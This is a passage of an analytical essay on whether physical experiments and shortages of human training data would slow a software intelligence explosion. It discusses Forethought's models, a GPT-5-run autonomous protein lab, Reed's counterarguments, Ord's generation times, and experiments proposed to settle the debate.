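But the coincidence is less strange than Loosemore and Goertzel suggest. A laboratory with more scientists than its equipment can support will stop hiring and buy equipment, so if it manages its budget well, it will end up wanting more of both. Its complaints about hiring show that another scientist would be useful, but not that a thousand times as many would be nearly a thousand times as useful, since the equipment would soon run short.

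The essay also relies on experiments where it seems to avoid them. To the objection that software may be too complex for a machine to improve, Loosemore and Goertzel answer that the machine could develop faster hardware instead. But they themselves give faster hardware as an example of something that requires a laboratory. And their most striking figure, a thousand years of new science and technology in one year, applies only if physical experiments don't become a significant limit, which is the point in dispute.

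Their argument shows that experiments can go faster than they do now, but it gives little idea of how much faster. The possible speedup varies from field to field.

### Particle physics and clinical trials

Particle physicists complain about a shortage of data. According to Amodei, they have invented many ingenious theories but can't choose between them, because accelerators produce so little relevant evidence that more than one theory fits it. Kelly writes that physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new without a collider. Amodei is slightly less pessimistic and thinks superintelligent physicists might help by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

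In medicine, how quickly a trial gives an answer depends partly on how well the drug works. Suppose half of patients with a disease survive for a year without treatment. If a drug raises this to 55%, researchers need about 1,600 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. If the drug raises it to 90%, they need only about 20 in each group. Amodei thinks clinical trials are slow largely because they have to measure drugs that barely work, such as cancer drugs that add a few months of life. Better drugs would need smaller trials, and researchers could recruit the patients sooner.

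He cites the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which regulators approved in nine months, and says two months would arguably have been enough. He thinks medicine could be transformed within a decade even with delays of about a year for good drugs in general.

But even if a drug is perfect, no trial can show within a month that it improves survival over a year. This matters most for ageing, which takes decades. Amodei hopes for a biomarker, such as a blood test that reveals within weeks whether a person is ageing more slowly. Researchers would have to check the test against how long people live. They might do this quickly with stored blood from people who have since died, if the samples contain the right substances. Otherwise they will have to wait, at least once, to see how long the people they test live.

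In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion, a commenter objects that nobody can be confident that most of these bottlenecks can't be bypassed. Amodei partly agrees. He expects intelligence to find ways around many of them over time, for instance by replacing some animal experiments with tests on cells, but he thinks some delay will remain.

Some kinds of self-improvement don't depend on either field. An AI that works on its own software can run its experiments on computers, without waiting for a patient or an accelerator. It might become very good at designing AI systems while still lacking the data to cure a disease or to do most jobs outside a computer.

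### A laboratory run by GPT-5

Automated laboratories let an AI system choose experiments that machines carry out. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe one that OpenAI built with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Its task was to find a cheaper recipe for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with the contents of burst bacteria instead of living cells. The test protein glows green, so a machine can measure a recipe's yield from the light.

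GPT-5 designed plates with 384 small wells. Each plate tested 78 recipes four times each and held known amounts of the protein for comparison. Software checked that the lab could carry out each design, and robotic arms moved the plates between instruments that added the ingredients, kept them warm and measured the results. GPT-5 then analysed the data, wrote notes on its findings and designed the next plates. The main experiment had six steps and took six months.

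The best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram. The previous record, which other researchers reported in August 2025, was $698. The yield rose by 27%, from 2.39 to 3.04 grams a litre.

GPT-5 didn't achieve this alone. Lysate (the contents of the burst bacteria) and DNA made up more than 90% of the cost of the record recipe. Whatever else GPT-5 added, the lab's standard procedure used a sixth less lysate and about 40% less DNA than that recipe. At the published prices, those two reductions account for more than four-fifths of the fall in the cost of a litre. After the third step, people also prepared a better lysate, changed the DNA, and gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools and the paper describing the record recipe. Results then improved sharply, but it is hard to say which change mattered most because so many were made at once.

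The model's notes contain better evidence of its own contribution. Before it had the paper, GPT-5 requested several ingredients that proved essential to the record recipe, including ribose and cheaper building blocks for RNA. Its mistakes were rare but basic. Two of the 480 plates had serious design faults. In one of them, a unit conversion error left only two sugars in every well, and the plate made no protein.

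The researchers also had another language model, acting as a senior scientist, grade the designs before the lab ran them. The grades apparently helped little, and the improvement came from the lab's measurements. The best recipes came from designs with both high and low grades, and costs kept falling in steps where the designs weren't graded at all. Silver and Sutton draw a similar distinction between an expert's opinion of a cake recipe and the taste of the cake.

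### Experiments per day

Counting follow-up work, the lab tested 36,000 recipes in six months and produced almost 150,000 measurements, or about 200 recipes and 800 measurements a day. At that rate, a lab could test Edison's 1,600 filament materials in about eight days, if they were as easy to test as drops of liquid.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost* claims that an autonomous lab can run thousands of reactions in the time a human team might run dozens. If this means a hundred times as many, the team would manage about eight measurements a day, enough to test two recipes four times each. The ratio is a company's round figure, and people with good equipment might do much better. If a technician filled one 96-well plate a day, the autonomous lab would be less than nine times as fast.

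Reaction times did little to limit how quickly the lab learned from its results. Most of the plates had to stay warm for 20 hours before their results could be read, but six such waits add up to only five days out of about 180. The capacity of the instruments and the work people did between steps probably account for much of the rest. For example, staff bought ingredients that GPT-5 had asked for and changed some stock solutions so that the machines could dispense them more accurately and less material would settle out.

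This supports Loosemore and Goertzel, since in this case the chemistry was far from being the main limit on speed. A perfectly organised lab could have completed six rounds in five days, about 36 times as fast. Even the 20 hours was not a firm minimum, because some plates spent only six hours in a shaking incubator. Six rounds of that length would take a day and a half. Going faster still would require a quicker reaction or a way to learn as much from fewer rounds.

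Searching for a recipe is also an easy case for automation, because the ingredients are known liquids, the result is a number that a machine can read, and thousands of tests can run side by side. The recipe that GPT-5 and the lab found is useful mainly for the protein they tested. When the researchers tried one of the best recipes on twelve other proteins, only six appeared clearly in a standard test and three more in a more sensitive one, so each new protein may need its own search.

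## Models and forecasts of self-improvement when human data runs out

In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems would build better AI systems at an accelerating rate while the stock of computer chips stayed roughly the same. Systems that work only on their own software don't have to wait for slow physical experiments, such as growing bacteria. But they would soon run short of human work to learn from, because people haven't written about methods that AI systems have yet to invent. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, examines in detail whether a shortage of data would stop such an explosion and concludes that it would only slow it down.

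### More researchers against harder research

The conclusion builds on a model by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Suppose one AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI software. After two months, the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two AIs finish it in a month and a half. If each doubling always needs 1.5 times as many papers as the last, each takes three quarters as long as the one before, and all the doublings fit into eight months. But if each needs three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 3 months, 4.5 months and so on, and progress keeps slowing.

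Eth and Davidson describe this contest with a number r, which is how many times software doubles each time the total amount of research doubles. With a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of software takes

2^(1/r) / 2

times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates if r is greater than 1. They cite an estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. At 1.4, each doubling takes 82% as long as the last. At 2.4 it takes about two thirds as long, and at 0.8 it takes 19% longer.

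The estimates count better training data as part of software, along with better algorithms. This makes them hard to extend into the future, because they come from years when people still supplied most of the data. If data become harder to improve without people, past progress is a poor guide to r. The 2026 paper accepts this criticism of many earlier forecasts, including its author's own.

### Quantity, quality and coverage

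A developer can lack data in three ways. It may need more of the kind it already has, such as more encyclopedia articles. It may need examples that show the same skills at a higher standard. Or it may have no data on some skill. For example, a company that has collected thousands of finished financial spreadsheets may have no record of how an analyst builds one.

Forethought doesn't expect the quantity of data to matter much during a software intelligence explosion. Researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment, and the software progress that forecasters extrapolate is largely progress in getting the same results with less computing and less data. A developer with a fixed number of chips also couldn't train on vastly more data.

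The other two shortages matter more, and their importance depends on the stage that AI development has reached:

| Stage | Main shortage | Forethought's expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI systems match human AI researchers | Records of research skills, such as judging which ideas are promising | Possibly a significant delay |
| During a software intelligence explosion | Data better than people can supply, and examples of newly invented methods | Slower progress that still accelerates |
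| Afterwards, as AI spreads to other jobs | Records of how people do those jobs | Most work in competitive industries automated within about a year |

The paper's confident claims therefore cover only what happens after AI systems match human researchers at AI research. The author has studied the earlier stage less. If what a model learns in one training exercise doesn't carry over to others, the author thinks developers may have to build exercises for most parts of a researcher's job.

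### The human-quality ceiling

Forethought uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best training data obtainable from human experts and from things people have built. A recording of a leading researcher designing an experiment is roughly at the ceiling, while a good student's attempt is below it. An exercise in which a model must rebuild a complicated program that people wrote is also roughly at the ceiling. So far, developers have brought their data closer to the ceiling, at first by filtering out bad text and more recently by paying specialists for demonstrations.

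Above the human ceiling, people have no better examples to offer, so AI systems have to create them. A model can think about a problem for a long time, and its successor can train on the result and learn to reach it quickly, much as AlphaGo Zero's network learned from its searches. Experts can also set tasks that they can't do themselves but whose results they can check. When a model succeeds at such a task, its solution is better than any example a person could have provided, and AI systems can learn from it.

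Forethought expects progress to become harder once human data runs out, because creating knowledge takes more work than collecting it. The paper also gives a reason to expect only a small slowdown: in many fields the data are already close to the limit of human knowledge, and if software hasn't been improving more slowly in those fields, reaching the limit can't matter very much. The rapid progress in mathematics during 2026 fits this view, although mathematics has proof checkers that most fields lack.

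### The paradigm tax

Current systems also need many examples. According to Forethought, a language model trains on at least 100,000 times as many tokens as a person ever processes. It learns how a transformer works from a huge number of tutorials, forum answers and programs, and would learn much less from the original research paper alone.

Suppose AI systems with this knowledge match human experts at AI research and then invent a replacement for the transformer. The only writing about the replacement would be their own. A human researcher might master the new method from a few papers, but the AI systems could fall below human level at research that uses it.

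Forethought calls this problem the paradigm tax. A developer can respond by having AI systems write a large, varied set of examples and practise with them, much as EntiGraph did with a small library. The developer can also look for training methods that need fewer examples, or keep using familiar methods and give up whatever a new one would have offered. Human researchers face a similar problem, since nobody has much experience with a new technique. AI systems might eventually learn new techniques faster than people do, because thousands of copies could practise at once.

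The paper gives two accounts of how long the lack of human data slows self-improvement. Its summary says that every new method comes without a body of human writing, so each step takes longer by roughly the same proportion. A later passage describes a slowdown that ends once AI systems can learn from a few examples. Progress could keep accelerating in both cases, but only the summary's account requires the slowdown to stay the same from one step to the next.

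### What a growing handicap would do

Suppose that without a data shortage, successive improvements would take 12, 8, 5.3 months and so on, each two thirds as long as the last. A fixed handicap makes every improvement take 50% longer. A compounding handicap multiplies the time by 1.5 for the first improvement, 1.5² for the second and 1.5³ for the third.

| Improvement | No handicap | Fixed 50% handicap | Handicap compounding at 50% |
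|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| Second | 8 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| Third | 5.3 months | 8 months | 18 months |
| Fourth | 3.6 months | 5.3 months | 18 months |
| Whole endless series | 36 months | 54 months | No limit |

Forethought is right that a fixed handicap doesn't prevent acceleration. Every step takes longer, but each still takes two thirds as long as the one before. With the compounding handicap, improvements continue at a steady pace.

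Even a growing handicap doesn't always have this effect. If it adds 50% to the first step, 100% to the second and 150% to the third, the steps take 18, 16 and 13.3 months, and the whole series takes 90. If it instead compounds at 20% per step, each step takes four fifths as long as the last and the series takes 72 months, twice the original 36. The author would be surprised if data shortages more than doubled the length of a software intelligence explosion. In this example, a compounding handicap would do so only if it grew by more than 20% per step.

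The example also favours Forethought, because making each step a third shorter than the last corresponds to an r at the top of the range for image recognition. At the central estimate, each doubling takes 82% as long as the last, so a handicap that grows by 22% with each doubling would be enough to cancel the acceleration.

### Is the handicap fixed?

Forethought expects a fixed handicap because human data are missing from every later step. A developer has no human examples to draw on when going from slightly superhuman AI to something better, or from there to something better still. This lack makes both steps harder, but it is no reason to expect the second to suffer more than the first.

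But although human data runs out only once, each new source of data after that may take more work to develop than the last. Forethought could answer that r already allows for research getting harder. It does, but researchers estimated r while people were still supplying useful data, so their estimates can't show how quickly making better data gets harder once people can no longer provide any. Benthall called this unknown the recalcitrance of data.

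The handicap could also stay fixed or even shrink. In self-play, for example, the data automatically get better as the program improves. Forethought also considers that data may have become gradually harder to improve as they approached the human-quality ceiling. Past progress would then include a series of small slowdowns that end at the ceiling, and later progress would accelerate more than the old trend suggests. The author thinks a single jump in difficulty is more likely, because collecting existing knowledge is so different from creating new knowledge.

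Other evidence suggests that the handicap could grow. In Yang's search for better ways to train language models, two of the three models soon levelled off even though they had exact scores to learn from. In fields without such scores, people will find it harder to spot mistakes in AI-written data as AI systems surpass humans, and each generation of systems may pass more mistakes on to the next. Neither side has the measurements over several generations needed to show whether the handicap grows.

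A reader commenting on the paper questioned whether acceleration would begin at all. Good judgement about which research to pursue may depend on learning from a few examples, because the methods keep changing. If so, AI systems would need human-like sample efficiency before a software intelligence explosion could start, rather than gaining it from the explosion.

### The case for a much longer delay

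Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* presents the opposing view of people who expect a lack of data to hold AI back for years. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, says that AI research requires many skills that each take real experience to learn. Researchers have to design experiments, coordinate dozens of projects, and run computing clusters the size of small cities. Much of the knowledge they need isn't written down, and some of it depends on studies that nobody has done, so even a more sample-efficient system would have no data to learn it from.

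People could create the data, but Reed thinks this would take a long time. He imagines every employee of TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, wearing a camera, describing their work aloud, and answering an AI's questions. The AI would first need months of recordings, the initial attempt would fail, and developers would have to learn how to use this new kind of data. Many small delays like these could add several years to an intelligence explosion. He also expects automated researchers to be particularly bad at inventing new paradigms, which both sides think AI still needs.

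Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training environments for leading AI developers, says the work depends on scarce human experts. To train a model to resist hidden malicious instructions, for example, his company needs people who are very good at attacking AI systems. Recordings of experts at work are usually too unstructured for current methods. He warns that anyone who tries to expand this work too quickly will "just produce slop".

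The difficulties increase when AI has to work in the physical world. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suspects that a model will need enormous numbers of expert demonstrations in every field. Synthetic data may not help, because a model has to understand a messy situation before it can write realistic examples of it, and it needs such examples to gain that understanding. Self-driving cars are a discouraging precedent. They have taken decades to develop, while AlphaZero mastered chess in hours, because safety limits how quickly developers can experiment on real roads.

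Transformer also reports Davidson's reply that learning from far less data must be possible, because a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Developers already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and he expects them to pay whatever it takes and find a way around the shortage.

Reed (2026) develops his argument further in *The Goodhart Singularity*, named after Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being useful once people make it a target. He thinks AI systems get good at whatever they can practise. Programmers leave behind their code, so a model trained on it can practise programming. For most other work, the internet contains descriptions and advice, and he compares training on these to training AlphaZero on chess commentary without any games. He argues that an AI confined to a data centre would keep improving its scores on its own tests, but the scores wouldn't show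 whether it could do the real job.

Reed doesn't think simulations can fill this gap. Customers may reveal whether they want a product only when someone offers it to them, so no simulator can contain that information beforehand. He compares the isolated AI to himself preparing for Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He plans his strategy for weeks, and the other players make his plans useless within minutes.

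Reed is right that some facts, such as next year's customer preferences, can't be worked out from old data, however long an AI thinks. But part of his argument doesn't apply to a software intelligence explosion. Filming TSMC's workers would help an AI learn to make chips, but a software intelligence explosion uses existing chips. AI companies also have direct access to AI research and can test a new training method by running it. Reed's argument is much stronger for law, medicine and management. Forethought partly agrees with him there, since it expects skill at AI research to grow much faster than skill in distant fields.

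### Learning other jobs afterwards

The two sides disagree most about how quickly AI would learn those other jobs. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, an AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. That would be plenty for a system that learns as efficiently as a person, but far too little for one that needs as many examples as today's models do.

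Forethought expects a software intelligence explosion to produce such an efficient learner. A network trained to play chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero learning method mastered both games. Similarly, a learning method developed on computer tasks might work on jobs outside the computer, even though the skills would not transfer. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on somebody finding the method. Forethought admits that it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of training language models has improved. Reed adds that much of the apparent progress in algorithms may come from better data.

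Companies might also refuse to share their records. In one of the paper's examples, three sandwich companies each make $1 a year. If all three sell their data to an AI developer, the industry makes $9, or $3 for each company. If only two sell, the industry makes $5 and the third company can demand $4 of it. Each company would rather be the one that holds out, so the deal may collapse. The author isn't sure how realistic this is, and thinks many companies would agree to share data if the resulting AI worked only for them.

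In Reed's alternative, progress is slower but still doesn't stop at human level. He expects AI systems to get the missing data by working throughout the economy, and says superintelligence is possible. Transformer concludes that the two sides disagree mainly about timing. One side expects the world to change within months of automated AI research, and the other expects it to take perhaps five or twenty years.

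### Steps that can't become arbitrarily short

The endless series that ends after 36 months also depends on steps shrinking to days, then minutes, then almost no time. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord calls the time it takes to go once round the feedback loop the generation time. He proves that capability can grow without limit by a fixed date only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough for their sum to be finite.

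Suppose that training a new model always takes at least a month. In the example without a handicap, the first seven improvements take about 34 months, and the eighth would take three weeks without this minimum. Instead, it takes a month, as does every improvement after it. If each improvement multiplies capability by the same factor, growth becomes exponential, which may still be very fast, but the growth rate stops rising. Ord thinks some kind of minimum generation time is very likely.

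Ord treats data as one of several possible ceilings. The data that developers have, or could collect during an intelligence explosion, lack a lot of information about many fields, especially things that people find hard to put into words. A very intelligent system might therefore be unable to acquire certain skills. Ord also warns that performance may level off where nobody can verify success, even for a system with unlimited computing power. An AI could then improve enormously at tasks with a verifier while remaining below skilled people at others. Of these models, Ord's comes closest to the original objection, but it sets a separate limit for each skill instead of a general one at human level.

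### Are the loops strong enough yet?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to measure whether AI progress can already sustain its own acceleration. They ask whether three effects, multiplied together, come to more than 1:

(return to research) × (boost to research from better AI) × (gain in AI from better software) > 1

Each effect is an elasticity, roughly the percentage change in one thing when another changes by 1%. The researchers assume software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, so the return to research is 1. For the last effect they use 6.5, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The boost must therefore exceed 1/6.5, so each extra point on the index has to make AI research about 15% more productive.

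Cunningham and colleagues use engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work to estimate that the actual boost is about 9%. That makes the product roughly 0.6, which is too low for acceleration to sustain itself. In a year when software efficiency triples, better AI would not quite double research productivity, but research effort must triple to keep up the pace. The gap isn't large given how rough these figures are, and the researchers think the boost has been rising.

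Their more detailed model includes data as an input to AI capability, but they found hardly any estimates of what developers spend on it, so the calculation has no separate figure for data. A data shortage would show up as a smaller gain in AI from better software. If that gain fell from 6.5 to 3.25, for example, the boost from each index point would have to be 31% instead of 15%.

In the model, AI research can also accelerate without similar progress elsewhere. AI systems might become excellent at improving algorithms, where results are easy to check, while a lack of data holds back the broader skills that most businesses need. A further loop could ease the shortage, because more capable AI earns more money to pay for data and also generates data as it is used in the economy. Cunningham and colleagues expect such economic loops to work more slowly than the loop in software.

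In the model, progress may also accelerate for a while and then stall if AI speeds up only the research it can easily check. The remaining work then limits the overall pace, as unavoidable waiting does in a laboratory.

In a research note from METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of the researchers say the evidence for any one of these bottlenecks, including data, is not overwhelming. They can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

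### Experiments that could narrow the disagreement

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that researchers have already learned most of what they can from theory and existing statistics. They want experiments to measure how much software progress comes from better data. Suppose an old algorithm with old data needs 100 hours of computing to reach a given level of skill, while a new algorithm with new data needs 20. If the old algorithm needed only 25 hours with the new data, most of the gain would have come from the data, and forecasts based on past progress would be more likely to fail if human examples ran short. Ho and Whitfill add that an intelligence explosion could still happen, because AI systems might improve data themselves by checking and filtering it.

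They also propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much each one discovers, to test whether computing power is a separate bottleneck. They estimate that computing power makes up about two thirds of the input to AI research. If so, multiplying only the number of researchers would cut the effective returns to a third, which is too low for an explosion. The main difficulty is cost, because a method that works in a small experiment may fail in a large one, and only a few companies can afford large experiments.

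Cunningham and colleagues ask AI developers to publish what they spend on data and on each of the other inputs to research. They suggest randomised trials to measure how much a more capable model raises researchers' productivity, which would be better evidence than engineers' estimates of their own speed-up. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many staff, twice as much computing, or both.

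Forethought describes a way for AI companies to find learning methods that transfer to new tasks, which could also be used to test whether a method transfers. A company could develop a learning method on programming and mathematics, then measure how much data it needs for World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and a badly designed government computer system. If it needed only a few examples of each, the method would probably transfer to many other jobs. The company could also check the method on a few tasks outside the computer.

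None of these proposals directly measures whether the handicap grows. To do that, researchers could train a model on text from before the transformer was invented, then teach it the transformer using only the original paper and material the model writes itself. They would record how much computing the model needed to match the skill of one trained on human tutorials, then repeat the experiment with several later inventions, each building on the last. If the extra computing stayed at about 50% each time, Forethought's assumption would look sound. If it kept multiplying, the acceleration Forethought predicts might never happen.
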